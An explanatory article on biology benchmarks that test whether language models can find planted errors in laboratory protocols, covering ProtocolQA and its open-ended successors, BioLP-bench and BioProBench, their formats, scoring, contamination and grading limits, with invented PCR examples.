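# Protocol-error and laboratory-practice question benchmarks in biology

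## What protocol-error questions are and why they were written

Protocol-error benchmarks are sets of questions about laboratory procedures that contain a mistake. A language model reads a procedure, often with an account of how the experiment failed, and has to find, explain or fix the mistake. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' requests to AI systems, treats tests of laboratory procedure as a distinct sub-field, with examples from 2023 onwards.

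Developers of AI research assistants read the scores to learn whether a model can help a biologist whose experiment has failed. People who assess AI risks use them to judge whether the same help would let an untrained person complete work that normally requires training.

### Protocols and small mistakes

A protocol is a written step-by-step procedure for a laboratory experiment that specifies the reagents (chemicals and biological materials), amounts, times and temperatures. In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 27,000 protocols from six public sources. They warn that even a minor misreading can make an experiment fail, waste resources or make the laboratory unsafe. Part of the reason is that the steps depend on one another. Scientists routinely adapt published protocols to new experiments, and in *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026)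 point out that a correct change must fit both the earlier choices and the later steps.

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA, is a convenient example because most biology laboratories run it. Each cycle has three stages. At about 94 °C the two strands of the DNA separate. In the second stage, called annealing, the machine cools the mixture so that primers, short pieces of DNA that match the two ends of the target, can stick to the separated strands. At about 72 °C an enzyme extends the primers into new strands. After about thirty cycles the scientist runs the product on a gel, where DNA of a single length forms a single band.

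The annealing temperature determines where the primers bind. If it is too low, they also bind to partly matching sequences and extra bands appear on the gel, while if it is too high, they don't bind at all and the gel stays blank. The margin can be as small as one degree. In *Establishing a TaqMan qPCR method for identification and quantification of Fritillaria hupehensis*, a paper on telling one medicinal plant from another, the reaction copied DNA from the wrong plant at 60–61 °C but not at 62 °C.

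Other reactions tolerate a much wider range of temperatures. *Emulsion PCR*, a study of a PCR variant that runs inside tiny droplets, found no significant change in yield between 50 and 70 °C. An odd-looking number in a protocol may therefore be harmless, and a reader has to know the particular reaction to tell.

### Recall, diagnosis and execution

Diagnosing a protocol error is usually harder than recalling its effect, even when both rely on the same fact. Someone may know that a low annealing temperature causes extra bands on a gel, but to diagnose the error they have to see the bands and work out that the temperature was too low. This is harder because an effect such as extra bands can have several causes, while a cause tends to have a typical effect.

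As a rule of thumb, *Exponential Megapriming PCR (EMP) Cloning* recommends starting with an annealing temperature near the lower of the two primers' melting temperatures (the temperature at which a primer separates from its matching DNA), then lowering it if there is too little product or raising it if there are unwanted bands. In practice, the cause of a problem is often less clear. In *Analysis of LRP1 gene mutation in developmental dysplasia of the hip*, researchers who saw unwanted products raised the annealing temperature from 50–53 °C to 55–58 °C. For one sample with concentrated DNA, they also tried using less of it. Most of the target regions were then clean enough to sequence. Both changes were sensible, and a scientist who only needs a clean gel has little reason to find out which one mattered more.

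Execution means carrying out the lab work itself. Scientists often find the right temperature for a pair of primers by trial rather than by reasoning. In *Selection and Validation of Reference Genes for Gene Expression Studies*, the researchers ran each pair across a gradient from 60 to 75 °C and kept the temperature that gave the highest yield of a single product. Doing this requires handling very small volumes accurately and having some experience reading gels.

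Much of this is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and seldom write down. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, includes muscle memory and sense memory under the term. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, call the physical part "somatic" tacit knowledge and note that multiple-choice tests generally do not measure it. OpenAI uses the term more loosely in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For one test, it defines a tacit-knowledge question as one whose answer requires tracking down the people who wrote the relevant papers or knowing people in the field, and a troubleshooting question as one that only people who have tried the protocol can answer. Such knowledge is obscure, but people who have it can put it into words. A written test can therefore measure it, but cannot measure how well someone pipettes.

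### Why evaluators looked beyond facts

A fact-recall hazard test is a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to dangerous biology, which evaluators use as a stand-in for dangerous capability. The usual example is WMDP-Bio, the 1,273-question biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write four-option questions on topics close to hazardous knowledge and removed the sensitive material, as described in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions are public, and a computer can mark them.

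Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. This mattered little while models scored badly. Once they scored well, their results were no longer evidence that they were safe, and did not show that they were dangerous either. Ho and Berg add that many of the questions read like a science quiz, and suggest this is because the set was meant more to support "unlearning", the removal of hazardous knowledge from a trained model, than to measure practical laboratory knowledge. Developers still attach Li and colleagues' caveat. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the chemistry part of WMDP as a forced-choice knowledge assessment that does not test whether a model can use its knowledge in a multistep task.

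Both groups of users wanted something more practical. FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, said in its announcement of *LAB-Bench* that most science evaluations "measure knowledge". It wrote tasks closer to a biologist's daily work, including ProtocolQA, a set on faulty protocols. On the risk side, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* lists detailed instructions and troubleshooting guidance for the wet lab (a laboratory that handles liquids, cells and chemicals) among the kinds of help that can be risky.

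When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it cited three multiple-choice tests, including ProtocolQA, as proxies for laboratory help. The blog post *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) argues that such a test can show that a model cannot help a novice only if the test is clearly easier than helping a real novice and the model clearly fails it. If the model passes, it may or may not be able to help. Practice questions thus have the same asymmetry as WMDP-Bio. Their advantage is that they test something closer to laboratory work, so a model has to be better at such work before its score stops being reassuring.

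### One mistake in four forms

Most of these tests rely on a planted error, a mistake that a test writer deliberately puts into a working protocol. *LabCompiler* (2026) plants four kinds: a replaced value or reagent, a deleted step, an inconsistency between steps, and an instruction too vague to follow. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) told their question writers to choose an error that would cause an unambiguous negative result.

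Suppose a student wants to copy a 400-letter stretch of a gene from baker's yeast. The primers melt at 60 and 62 °C, and the working protocol has them anneal at 60 °C. A test writer changes that figure to 45 °C. The same mistake can then become four quite different questions, all of them invented here for illustration. The simplest asks for recall:

> What usually happens when the annealing temperature is too low? (a) The DNA strands stay together. (b) Primers bind at unintended sites. (c) The enzyme breaks down. (d) The primers fail to bind.

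This wording gives the cause, so someone can answer the question with one sentence from a textbook, without reading a protocol or interpreting a gel.

A troubleshooting question describes a failed experiment and asks for the cause or the remedy. In multiple-choice form, with the full protocol attached, it might run:

> The gel shows the expected band and four others. Which change is most likely to help? (a) Anneal at 60 °C instead of 45 °C. (b) Double the template DNA. (c) Run ten more cycles. (d) Lengthen the extension stage.

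Now the answerer has to reason from the result, but the options make the answer easier to guess. Option (a) prints the faulty value beside the correct one. The other three all give the reaction more material or more time, which is a poor way to get rid of unwanted product, so a person with a general feel for PCR could choose (a) without opening the protocol. FutureHouse acknowledged that models can beat chance on its own questions by ruling out unlikely options and guessing. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) discarded every question in WMDP-Bio, a recall test, that three language models could answer from the options alone. That left 868 of the 1,273 questions, so about a third had been open to this kind of guessing.

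An open-ended question is one that the answerer must answer in free text, with no options to choose from:

> The gel shows the expected band and four others. What single change to the protocol would correct this?

The answerer must now think of the possible causes (temperature, amount of template, primer design, number of cycles) and check each against the protocol. The extra bands are still a strong clue because they suggest that primers are binding in the wrong places, and the answerer also knows from the question that one change is enough.

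Free-text answers are harder to mark than multiple-choice ones. The usual solution is a model grader, a language model that marks answers against a reference answer or rubric. FutureHouse kept to multiple choice in 2024 because it did not think models were reliable enough to grade most of its categories. Even a reliable grader needs a fair reference answer. The researchers in the hip study, for example, tried both raising the annealing temperature and using less template DNA. If the reference gives only the first, it is unclear how to mark an answer that proposes the second. Laurent and colleagues reduce the problem by asking for only one important error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once.

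The last form describes no result at all:

> Does this protocol contain an error that would make the experiment fail? If so, where?

Without the clue, the answerer has to compare every value with the rest of the protocol. A temperature of 45 °C might be correct with other primers, and is a mistake here only because of the melting temperatures given elsewhere. The answerer must also be willing to accept a correct protocol, and models are poor at this. In *BioPRM* (2026), two commercial models wrongly flagged about 43% and 50% of the correct protocols.

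This form may be the hardest of the four, but it is not the only realistic one. It resembles proofreading a protocol before the experiment, whereas a troubleshooting question resembles working out afterwards why a gel failed. A laboratory needs both skills, and a model could be good at one and weak at the other. None of the four forms involves rerunning the reaction.

### What a score depends on

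A score of 50% on such a test means little without an expert baseline, the score of trained scientists on the same questions under stated conditions. Baselines differ between tests. For one open-ended test, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and compares models with their consensus score. For another, it recruited 12 and uses the score of the expert at the 80th percentile. FutureHouse let its human participants use any tool except AI chat programs, but warned that many had not found its most laborious questions, on DNA cloning, worth their time, so outscoring them on those questions is weak evidence of a model's ability.

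Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or source protocols in a model's training data, can inflate a score. Planted-error tests are especially vulnerable because their source protocols are often public. A model that has memorised the original protocol could flag 45 °C as a change from that text, even without any knowledge of primers. FutureHouse withheld 20% of its questions so that it could detect models trained on the rest, but this doesn't address source protocols that are already online. To reduce that problem in one test, OpenAI had scientists write out protocols they had used themselves, and it altered several steps of any that came from a publication.

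Even a clean test can become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. By June 2025, Ho and Berg had judged two of the three most common public biorisk benchmarks, WMDP and LAB-Bench, to be largely saturated.

The most fundamental problem is validity, or how well a score measures the ability it is taken to measure. Ho and Berg doubt that artificial errors resemble the ones people make, and point out that in practice a person can look up the correct published protocol. *LabCompiler* partly addresses the first concern with a second set of questions, based on real errors that experts found in student teams' protocols from iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition.

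Similar tests can also show very different gaps between the same models. BioLP-bench asks a model to find the mistake that would ruin a protocol while ignoring harmless changes, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as open-ended and model-graded. A commenter under *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* compared two models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% on ProtocolQA and 7.1% on BioLP-bench, while GPT-4o scored 53% and 17%. If BioLP-bench is harder, that would explain why both models did worse on it, but it does not readily explain why GPT-4o scored more than double Claude 3.5 Sonnet there when the two were nearly level on ProtocolQA. The difference in format may account for some of this, but the commenter concluded that nobody knew the cause.

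These benchmarks therefore raise two questions. The first is whether their scores track practical competence better than scores on fact-recall tests do, which only studies of people working in a lab can settle. Los Alamos National Laboratory observed non-experts using AI guidance to engineer harmless bacteria that produce insulin, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* reports a "considerable gap" between what digital benchmarks had suggested and what models achieved in the wet lab. The second is how models compare with trained scientists, which will depend heavily on which scientists took the test, what they could look up, and how hard they tried.

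## ProtocolQA and its open-ended successors

ProtocolQA exists in three versions. FutureHouse published the original in 2024 as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI later rewrote the questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and a successor, ProtocolQA2, appeared in 2026 with new questions on longer protocols. In every version, the questions describe the failed result of a protocol with a planted error, and the model must identify the cause or the remedy. Because the task stays the same, comparing the versions gives some idea of how much of a score comes from understanding the experiment and how much from the form of the question.

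### The multiple-choice original

ProtocolQA is one of eight categories in LAB-Bench, which has 2,457 questions. FutureHouse argued that a model would have to do about as well as people in every category to be valuable as a scientific assistant, but that this would not be enough. It thought high accuracy probably would be enough only on a separate set of 41 questions about DNA cloning. The ProtocolQA questions need no database or special software, so FutureHouse could not attribute the models' poor results in 2024 to missing tools, as it did for several other categories.

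The question writers started from published protocols and changed or left out individual steps. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, a model has to analyse the hypothetical outcome of the flawed version and work out which step to change or add. Suppose the yeast PCR protocol from the previous section omits the enzyme, and the gel comes out blank. The right option would be to add the enzyme before the first cycle. An omission like this can be harder to spot than a changed value, because no number looks odd.

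Each question also offers the option "Insufficient information", so a model can decline to answer. FutureHouse therefore used three measures: accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly; coverage, the share attempted; and precision, the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Accuracy equals precision multiplied by coverage. A model that attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 42 right has an accuracy of 42% and a precision of 70%, while one that attempts all 100 and gets 50 right scores 50% on both. The second model has higher accuracy, but a biologist about to repeat a three-day experiment might prefer the first because it gives 18 wrong answers instead of 50.

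Precision is easy to inflate, though. FutureHouse based its warning about guessing by elimination mainly on the cloning questions, where some models raised their precision above chance by declining the hard questions and guessing at the easier ones, without being able to work out any of the answers. FutureHouse concluded that multiple-choice tests need well-made wrong options, and that people should check the results by marking free-text answers.

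Published ProtocolQA scores may not all be based on the same questions. The public 80% of LAB-Bench contains 108 ProtocolQA questions, but the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives the benchmark's size as 82. Sources also differ on what the test measures. FutureHouse's announcement lists ProtocolQA under "designing biological protocols", although the questions involve repairing protocols rather than designing them. LLM Stats' leaderboard page, *ProtocolQA*, describes it as a test of "dual-use biological knowledge relevant to bioweapons development". The protocols are common laboratory procedures, so any connection to weapons rests on the assumption that someone who can repair an ordinary experiment could also repair a dangerous one.

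LLM Stats lists only one model, xAI's Grok-4.1 Thinking, with a score of 79.0%. That is far above the roughly 50% that two leading models reached in 2024, so models have improved a great deal, at least on the multiple-choice form.

### Taking away the options

OpenAI converted 108 ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions. The public part of ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so OpenAI probably used all of it. Each question introduces what OpenAI calls an "egregious" error into a common published protocol, describes the result of carrying the protocol out, and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI considers this form harder and more realistic than the original multiple-choice format. A biologist who gets a blank gel has to come up with possible explanations without a list to choose from.

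Some simple arithmetic shows how much the options can be worth. Suppose a model can work out a share *k* of the answers unaided, and guesses at the rest from *n* options. Its expected score is then

*k* + (1 − *k*)/*n*.

If a model scores 79% and guesses blindly among four options, *k* is 72%, so luck has added only 7 percentage points. If it can rule out two of the four options before guessing, *n* falls to 2 and *k* to 58%, so luck has added 21 points that would disappear in a free-text test. Elimination can therefore inflate scores much more than blind guessing, which is why FutureHouse put so much weight on the quality of the wrong options.

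Answer options can also help a model by reminding it of a cause it would not have thought of, which the formula does not account for. A model that recognises the right answer on seeing it counts as "knowing" it under the formula, even though it might never have proposed that answer itself. This difference matters a lot for a research assistant, because thinking of the cause is most of the work.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking and the models it was compared with all scored below its PhD scientists' consensus score of 54% on the open-ended version. Grok-4.1 Thinking's 79% on the multiple-choice version is at least 25 points higher. This gap is only a rough measure of the effect of removing the options, because the models come from different companies, the prompts may have differed, and the 79% comes from a secondary listing. Still, if the options didn't contribute to the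 gap, Grok-4.1 Thinking would have to be much better at biology than OpenAI's models, and nothing else here suggests that it is. A proper test would give one model the same questions in both forms.

Part of the gap may also come from the marking, since a strict grader will reject some reasonable free-text answers that don't match the reference. Removing the answer options therefore eliminates undeserved marks but can also eliminate some deserved ones.

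### Building ProtocolQA2

ProtocolQA2 is part of LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench developed by Edison Scientific, a company that wants to automate scientific discovery. Announcing it in February 2026, Laurent and colleagues said one of their goals was to make it harder than the original, because models had saturated some parts of LAB-Bench or surpassed people on them. They also dropped the multiple-choice format throughout.

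Experts under contract wrote all 125 questions in the protocol part, starting from working protocols. Many of these came from protocols.io, a website where scientists share their methods, or from STAR Methods, the structured methods sections of Cell Press journals. Experts could also submit their own protocols, including unpublished ones. Laurent and colleagues favoured long and complex procedures because a planted error is easier to find in a short protocol.

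The expert then introduces one error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would cause an unambiguous negative result. In the yeast PCR, lowering the annealing temperature from 60 °C to 58 °C would be a poor choice because the reaction might work as well as before or produce one faint extra band. Raising it to 75 °C would be much better because the primers, which melt at 60 and 62 °C, could not bind, and the gel would be blank.

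"Unambiguous" here describes the result, whose cause can still be uncertain. A blank gel is as clear a failure as PCR can produce, but it also appears if someone forgets the enzyme, leaves out a primer or uses degraded DNA. The text of the protocol narrows the possibilities. If it includes the enzyme and both primers, the temperature is the obvious candidate. This only works if the original protocol had no serious faults of its own, which is a reasonable assumption if someone has used it successfully, but perhaps less so if it is untested.

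The expert then writes a question that describes a scenario and the failed result, and asks for an error that would cause it. Some questions provide the altered protocol as a document, such as a PDF, and the model has to find the error there. This is closer to how a scientist would ask for help, but it makes the score depend partly on how well the model's software reads documents. Laurent and colleagues had a similar problem with their DNA-sequence tasks, where GPT-5.2 Pro's score suffered because its API did not accept the right file types.

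The question ends by asking for a single important error, which makes marking fairer but also gives the model information that a scientist with a failed experiment lacks. The scientist doesn't know that the protocol is at fault, let alone that it contains a single mistake. On the other hand, ProtocolQA2 gives the model only one attempt, while a real user can try the model's first suggestion, report that it did not work and ask for another.

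### Scores with and without tools

Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* leaderboard lists runs from January to March 2026. Every model received the protocols as files. The tools were mainly web search and code execution.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 53.6% | 61.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6% | 58.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.8% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% |
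| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 41.6% |

The best result, 61.6%, is 77 correct answers out of 125. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73 correctly. This gap of four questions is too small to rank the two models, because a score near 50% on a test of this length has a standard error (the typical error that comes from the choice of questions) of about 4.5 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the 20-point difference between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2.

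All five models did better with tools. Four gained between 3 and 8 points, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained more than 18. However, the runs with tools are also labeled "high", which means that the models put more effort into reasoning before they answered, and the runs without tools have no such label. The improvement may therefore come from web search, longer reasoning, or both, and these effects can't be separated using the leaderboard.

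Edison Scientific also lists several "retry" runs. In these, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 48.4% without tools and 31.4% with them, almost the reverse of the figures above. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 125. A retry of GPT-5.2 Pro used about 25,000 tokens (the units of text that a model processes), compared with 1.4 million in the main run, far too few to read 125 long protocols. These entries probably cover only some of the questions, perhaps those that failed to run at first, so they are poor evidence that a model's performance varies between runs.

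A better check on repeatability comes from a separate rerun of Laurent and colleagues' questions in June 2026, using code that Generality Labs maintains. GPT-5.2 scored 44.7%, with a standard error of 4.5 points, which is within one standard error of the original 41.6%. The model grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to mark two of the answers, and Generality Labs excluded them. Counting them as wrong would have lowered the score to 44.0%. The effect is tiny here, but it could matter in a test with more questions on sensitive organisms, where a grader might refuse more often.

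### Why the scores fell

Laurent and colleagues compared model accuracy on LABBench2 and LAB-Bench for each family of tasks that both contain. Every model scored lower on LABBench2 in every family, by 26 to 46 percentage points. They attribute the drop to more realistic questions, including ones that require free-text answers and ones where the model has to open a file or find a source.

The drop can't be attributed solely to removing the answer options. The range covers literature searches, databases and DNA sequences as well as protocols, so it isn't an estimate for protocols in particular. Within the protocol family, the questions are new, and so are most or all of the protocols, which tend to be longer and are sometimes supplied as PDFs. A model now grades the answers, which were previously marked by comparing letters. Laurent and colleagues also chose material to make the test harder,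 so some of the drop would probably have occurred even if they had kept multiple choice.

Their own work on figures shows how to separate such effects. They wrote 101 questions about scientific figures and asked each in three ways: with the image supplied, with the whole paper supplied, and with nothing supplied, so that the model had to find the paper first. Scores fell at each stage. Because the questions stayed the same, the difference between the first two scores shows how much performance drops when the model has to locate the figure in a long document. They did not report a similar comparison for ProtocolQA2, but it would be easy enough to make one by giving a model the same altered protocol as plain text and as a PDF, and by adding answer options to half of the questions.

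For now, OpenAI's version is better evidence than ProtocolQA2 of how answer options affect scores, because it kept the original questions. However, no one has published a single model's scores on those questions both with and without options. Together, the two benchmarks suggest that models do considerably worse without options, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What models still get wrong

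Agents, systems that let a model plan, use software and check its work over many steps, have since passed the leaderboard's best score. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe one of these, ProtoPilot, in *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols*. They designed it to write protocols and turn them into code for laboratory robots. In *Operon-S1*, Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran ProtoPilot on ProtocolQA2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the underlying model, splitting the questions into a development half and a test half. On the development half, 780 of 1,060 graded answers were correct (about 74%). On the test half, ProtoPilot answered 47 of 62 questions correctly in a single run (about 76%).

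These figures are not strictly comparable with those on the leaderboard. Hou and colleagues used the official grading instructions but a different grader model, and ProtoPilot had access to written guidance on auditing protocols. But they ran the test offline, so the agent could not search the web for the original protocols. A gain of more than ten points in less than a year suggests that ProtocolQA2 may not stay difficult for long.

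Most of the wrong answers attributed the failure to a prominent but standard part of the protocol, placed the fault at the wrong step, or made only partial use of the protocol's controls. A control is a parallel reaction with a known expected result. If a PCR fails on a new sample but the same mixture works on DNA that the scientist has copied before, the annealing temperature is probably fine and the sample is the more likely problem. A model that ignores the control can easily misidentify the temperature as the problem, because it is the most familiar cause of a blank gel.

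Other wrong answers came from mistaking a second oddity in the text for the planted error, overlooking a missing or swapped reagent, or restoring the wrong original value. Some came from relying on a reference value that was itself the planted error. In the yeast protocol, a test writer could leave the temperature at 45 °C and change the primers' printed melting temperatures to match. A reader who only compared these temperatures would miss the error but could find it by calculating the melting temperatures from the primers' sequences.

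Hou and colleagues call these errors of diagnosis, and tried to reduce them by having a separate decision model run three yes-or-no checks on each draft answer. It checks whether the answer names one step and a concrete change, whether the step matches the text of the protocol, and whether the change would explain and fix the symptom. They also added a reminder for when the agent fails to open the document. In the test half, the agent got 51 of 62 questions right with these additions and 47 without them, a difference too small to rule out chance. Checking whether an answer has the right form seems to help a little at most. That makes sense if the agent has picked the wrong cause, because a wrong cause can be just as specific and plausible as the right one.

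The errors were also concentrated in a few questions. The development half has 62 questions, and each received about 17 graded answers. Fourteen of the questions accounted for 191 of the 280 wrong answers, so the agent failed on these about 80% of the time and on the others about 11% of the time. Careless mistakes would be spread more evenly. Either those 14 questions are consistently hard for this agent, or something is wrong with the questions.

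### Right answers that are not in the key

A question can be at fault when a good answer differs from the planted error. Suppose the yeast protocol anneals at 75 °C and the gel is blank, but the original protocol also used only 20 cycles, which was enough because the scientist who wrote it had plenty of DNA. A model that blames the small number of cycles has named a real cause of blank gels, and a human expert might well give the same answer before looking at the primers. The reference answer mentions only the temperature, so the grader will probably mark the model wrong.

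ProtocolQA2 requires the model to name an error that *would cause* the result, which allows for more than one cause. OpenAI's version requires a fix for the procedure, which excludes adding cycles to this PCR because the primers still could not bind at 75 °C. However, one fault can have several fixes. If the planted error is an annealing temperature of 45 °C and the reference answer is 60 °C, a model might suggest 56 °C. Many scientists would start there and get a clean band. A strict grader would fail the answer because the number is different, while a lenient one would pass it because the model found the right step and moved the temperature in the right direction. Hou and colleagues counted restoring a value other than the original as a type of error, though in principle some of those answers could work in the lab.

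In another part of LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues graded answers without matching them to a reference. A task that asks a model to design primers has many correct answers, so they wrote a program that simulates the PCR and accepts any primers that produce the right piece of DNA. No such program exists for a typical protocol question, because nobody can simulate a whole experiment on cells or tissue in enough detail to see whether a proposed change would fix it. The alternatives are to have experts judge each unusual answer, which is slow, or to run the experiment.

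Laurent and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the reliability of the grading, and list tasks with several valid or partly correct answers as a problem for future work. A strict grader would probably understate what a model can do, while a lenient one that accepts any confident answer about roughly the right step could overstate it. A good start would be for a few biologists to read the 14 questions that ProtoPilot kept failing, along with its answers. If most of the answers were clearly wrong, the score of about 74% would be fair. If several were defensible, the test's ceiling would be well below 100%, and models could be closer to it than they appear.

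### Contamination

The original questions have been online since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. FutureHouse withheld 20% of the questions, but for ProtocolQA these provide only a weak check on this. If it withheld the same share of each category, there are only about 27 private ProtocolQA questions to compare with the 108 public ones, and a model's scores on the two sets could differ by around 20 points by chance. The comparison would reveal whether a model had memorised nearly all the public questions, but would probably miss a ten-point gain from memorisation.

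OpenAI's version is also vulnerable to contamination. Removing the answer options protects against guessing, but a model that remembers the correct option can still write it out in its own words. Severe contamination should produce high scores, though, and OpenAI's models stayed below 54%, so memorisation cannot have helped them very much.

ProtocolQA2 initially had a lower risk of contamination because its questions were new and some of its protocols had never been published. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro were run in January, before the February announcement, so they are unlikely to have trained on the questions. All 125 questions are now public, including those based on unpublished protocols, so training data from after February 2026 may include them.

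Web search raises a related problem even when the training data are clean. Many of the source protocols are on protocols.io or in Cell Press journals, so a model with a search tool could find the original and report the difference. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the test is for. The comparison would help a scientist who wants a working protocol, but it would reveal very little about whether the model can diagnose a failure in a new procedure, which has no published original. Scores without web access are the better guide to diagnosis, and the leading models in early 2026 got just over half of the questions right under that condition.

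Developers can also tune a system to a public test without training on its questions. Hou and colleagues measured this on LABBench2's DNA-sequence questions by giving their agent conventions taken from the published scoring code, such as how to calculate certain quantities. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 77.4% to 90.8% because the agent gave more answers in the form the scoring code accepts, not because it had become better at biology. Protocol questions have fewer such conventions, but a developer could still learn what kinds of error the question writers tend to plant.

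It is hard to filter benchmark material out of training data by matching text. When Hou and colleagues trained a small decision model on 154 newly written protocols, they removed any training example that shared a run of eight words with the ProtocolQA2 questions, answers or protocol files. None of the 154 protocols matched the questions or answers, yet the filter removed 535 training examples, mainly or entirely because of matches with the protocol files. Laboratory writing is full of stock phrases about incubating, spinning and washing, so two scientists can easily write the same eight words independently. A filter of this kind will discard harmless text and miss paraphrased copies of a protocol.

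## Tests that ask for an error without describing the failed result

ProtocolQA describes the failed result, which narrows down the steps that could contain the error. If a 20-step protocol for the yeast PCR ends in a blank gel, a reader can ignore the instructions for storing leftover DNA.

Without the result, the reader has to judge all 20 steps. If only one is wrong, the reader must also recognize that the other 19 should be left alone. This can be difficult because protocols are full of details that look arbitrary. A two-minute pause may be essential, or the scientist who wrote the protocol may have needed time to label tubes. A reader who objects to everything unusual will probably find the error, but will also report several that don't exist.

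BioLP-bench, BioProBench, BioPRM and LabCompiler all include tasks of this kind. They differ in how much of the protocol the model is given and in whether "nothing is wrong" can be the right answer.

### A fatal change among harmless ones

Igor Ivanov published BioLP-bench, a test whose free-text answers are graded by a model, in 2024. Each protocol contains several changes, only one of which would make the experiment fail. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the protocols cover 11 techniques, including PCR, DNA sequencing and ELISA, which uses antibodies to measure a protein.

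In the yeast protocol, a test writer might raise the annealing temperature from 60 °C to 75 °C, reverse the order in which the scientist adds the two primers, and lengthen a brief spin that collects the liquid at the bottom of the tube. Only the temperature change matters, so a model that treats any departure from normal practice as a mistake could easily choose the wrong change.

The harmless changes also make memorisation less useful, because a model that had memorised the published protocol would still have to identify which of the three differences stops the reaction.

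The weakness of this design is that the test writer has to be right about every change. Reversing the primers is safe in any PCR, but many changes are safe only within limits. Five extra cycles might not affect a clean reaction but could add unwanted bands to a marginal one. If a supposedly harmless change could ruin the experiment, a model that named it would lose a mark for a reasonable answer.

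BioLP-bench also doesn't test whether a model would wrongly report an error in a working protocol. Since every protocol contains a fatal change, the model can name the step that looks most suspicious. Even with this help, the four open-weight models in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* got at most a quarter of the answers right.

### Single steps in BioProBench

Liu and colleagues presented BioProBench at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It is much larger than BioLP-bench and mostly avoids having to mark free-text answers. Its corpus contains 26,933 protocols from 16 areas of biology, more than two thirds of which come from protocols.io and JoVE, a journal that publishes methods as videos. Liu and colleagues made 556,171 items for five tasks from these protocols. They used about 1,000 per task to test models and intended most of the rest for training.

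In the error-correction task, the model judges whether a single step is valid but doesn't correct it. It sees the step, a short description of what that part of the protocol is for, and the steps immediately before and after. This is considerably narrower than checking a whole protocol. In the yeast PCR, the 45 °C annealing step sits between the stages at 94 °C and 72 °C. Neither stage includes the primers' melting temperatures, so a model might suspect that 45 °C is low but could not establish that it is too low for this reaction.

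Liu and colleagues planted the errors by having a language model make one small change to a reagent, a parameter (such as a time or temperature) or an operation in a step. The original protocol determined which part of the step the model could change. Automatic checks then removed malformed items and those whose text differed too much from the source. Five biologists with PhDs reviewed a random sample of more than 55,000 items and every item in the test set.

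The review is thorough for a dataset of this size, but it relies on reading the protocols rather than running them. A biologist can confirm that a changed temperature looks wrong without knowing whether the experiment would fail. The review should catch obvious mistakes in the answer key, but it probably misses some changes that a reaction would tolerate.

Liu and colleagues tested ten general-purpose models, all from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Accuracy on the error task ranged from 56% to 65%. About half of the test steps contained an error, so a model could score about 50% by calling every step valid. GPT-4-turbo came close to doing this. It caught only 16% of the errors, although 80% of the steps it flagged contained one.

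Calculations from the published figures show that GPT-4-turbo flagged about 4% of sound steps as errors, while DeepSeek-R1, which caught 66% of the errors, flagged about 40%. Much of the difference between these models therefore comes from how readily they flag steps as wrong.

The same calculation changes the interpretation of an experiment in which Liu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning before answering. They report a large improvement for models trained to reason. QwQ-32B, an open-weight model, went from catching 54% of the errors to catching 89%, but the share of sound steps it flagged also rose, from about 28% to 61%. It had mainly become more likely to flag any step, and its accuracy rose only from 63% to 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement was more useful, because it caught 59% of the errors instead of 51% while still flagging about 22% of sound steps.

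Some of the correct verdicts also came with wrong explanations. A model grader compared each model's stated reason with the planted error, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, had a consistency score of only 45%. Human experts agreed with the grader on 94% of a 200-item sample. A true-or-false question gives full marks for a correct verdict whatever the reason, so accuracy on this task overstates how often the models understood the error.

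### Putting steps in order

In BioProBench's step-ordering task, a program shuffles either the main stages of a protocol or the smaller steps within one stage, and the model has to restore the original order. The task contains no planted error, but it tests whether the model understands which steps need the results of others, and error detection depends on that understanding.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with exactly the right order in 51.8% of cases. Liu and colleagues also used Kendall's tau, which gives partial credit by comparing every pair of steps:

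τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs.

A perfect order scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. Gemini's average of 0.81 means it put about 90% of pairs of steps in the right order. So most of its sequences were nearly right, though almost half contained at least one mistake. Longer sequences were harder, and models sometimes dropped a step or added one that wasn't on the list.

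Exact matching probably exaggerates how often models fail. A scientist can prepare the gel before or during the PCR, but the scoring accepts only the published order, so a model can lose the mark for a sequence that would work in the laboratory. Putting two steps in the wrong order when one uses the product of the other would be better evidence of poor understanding.

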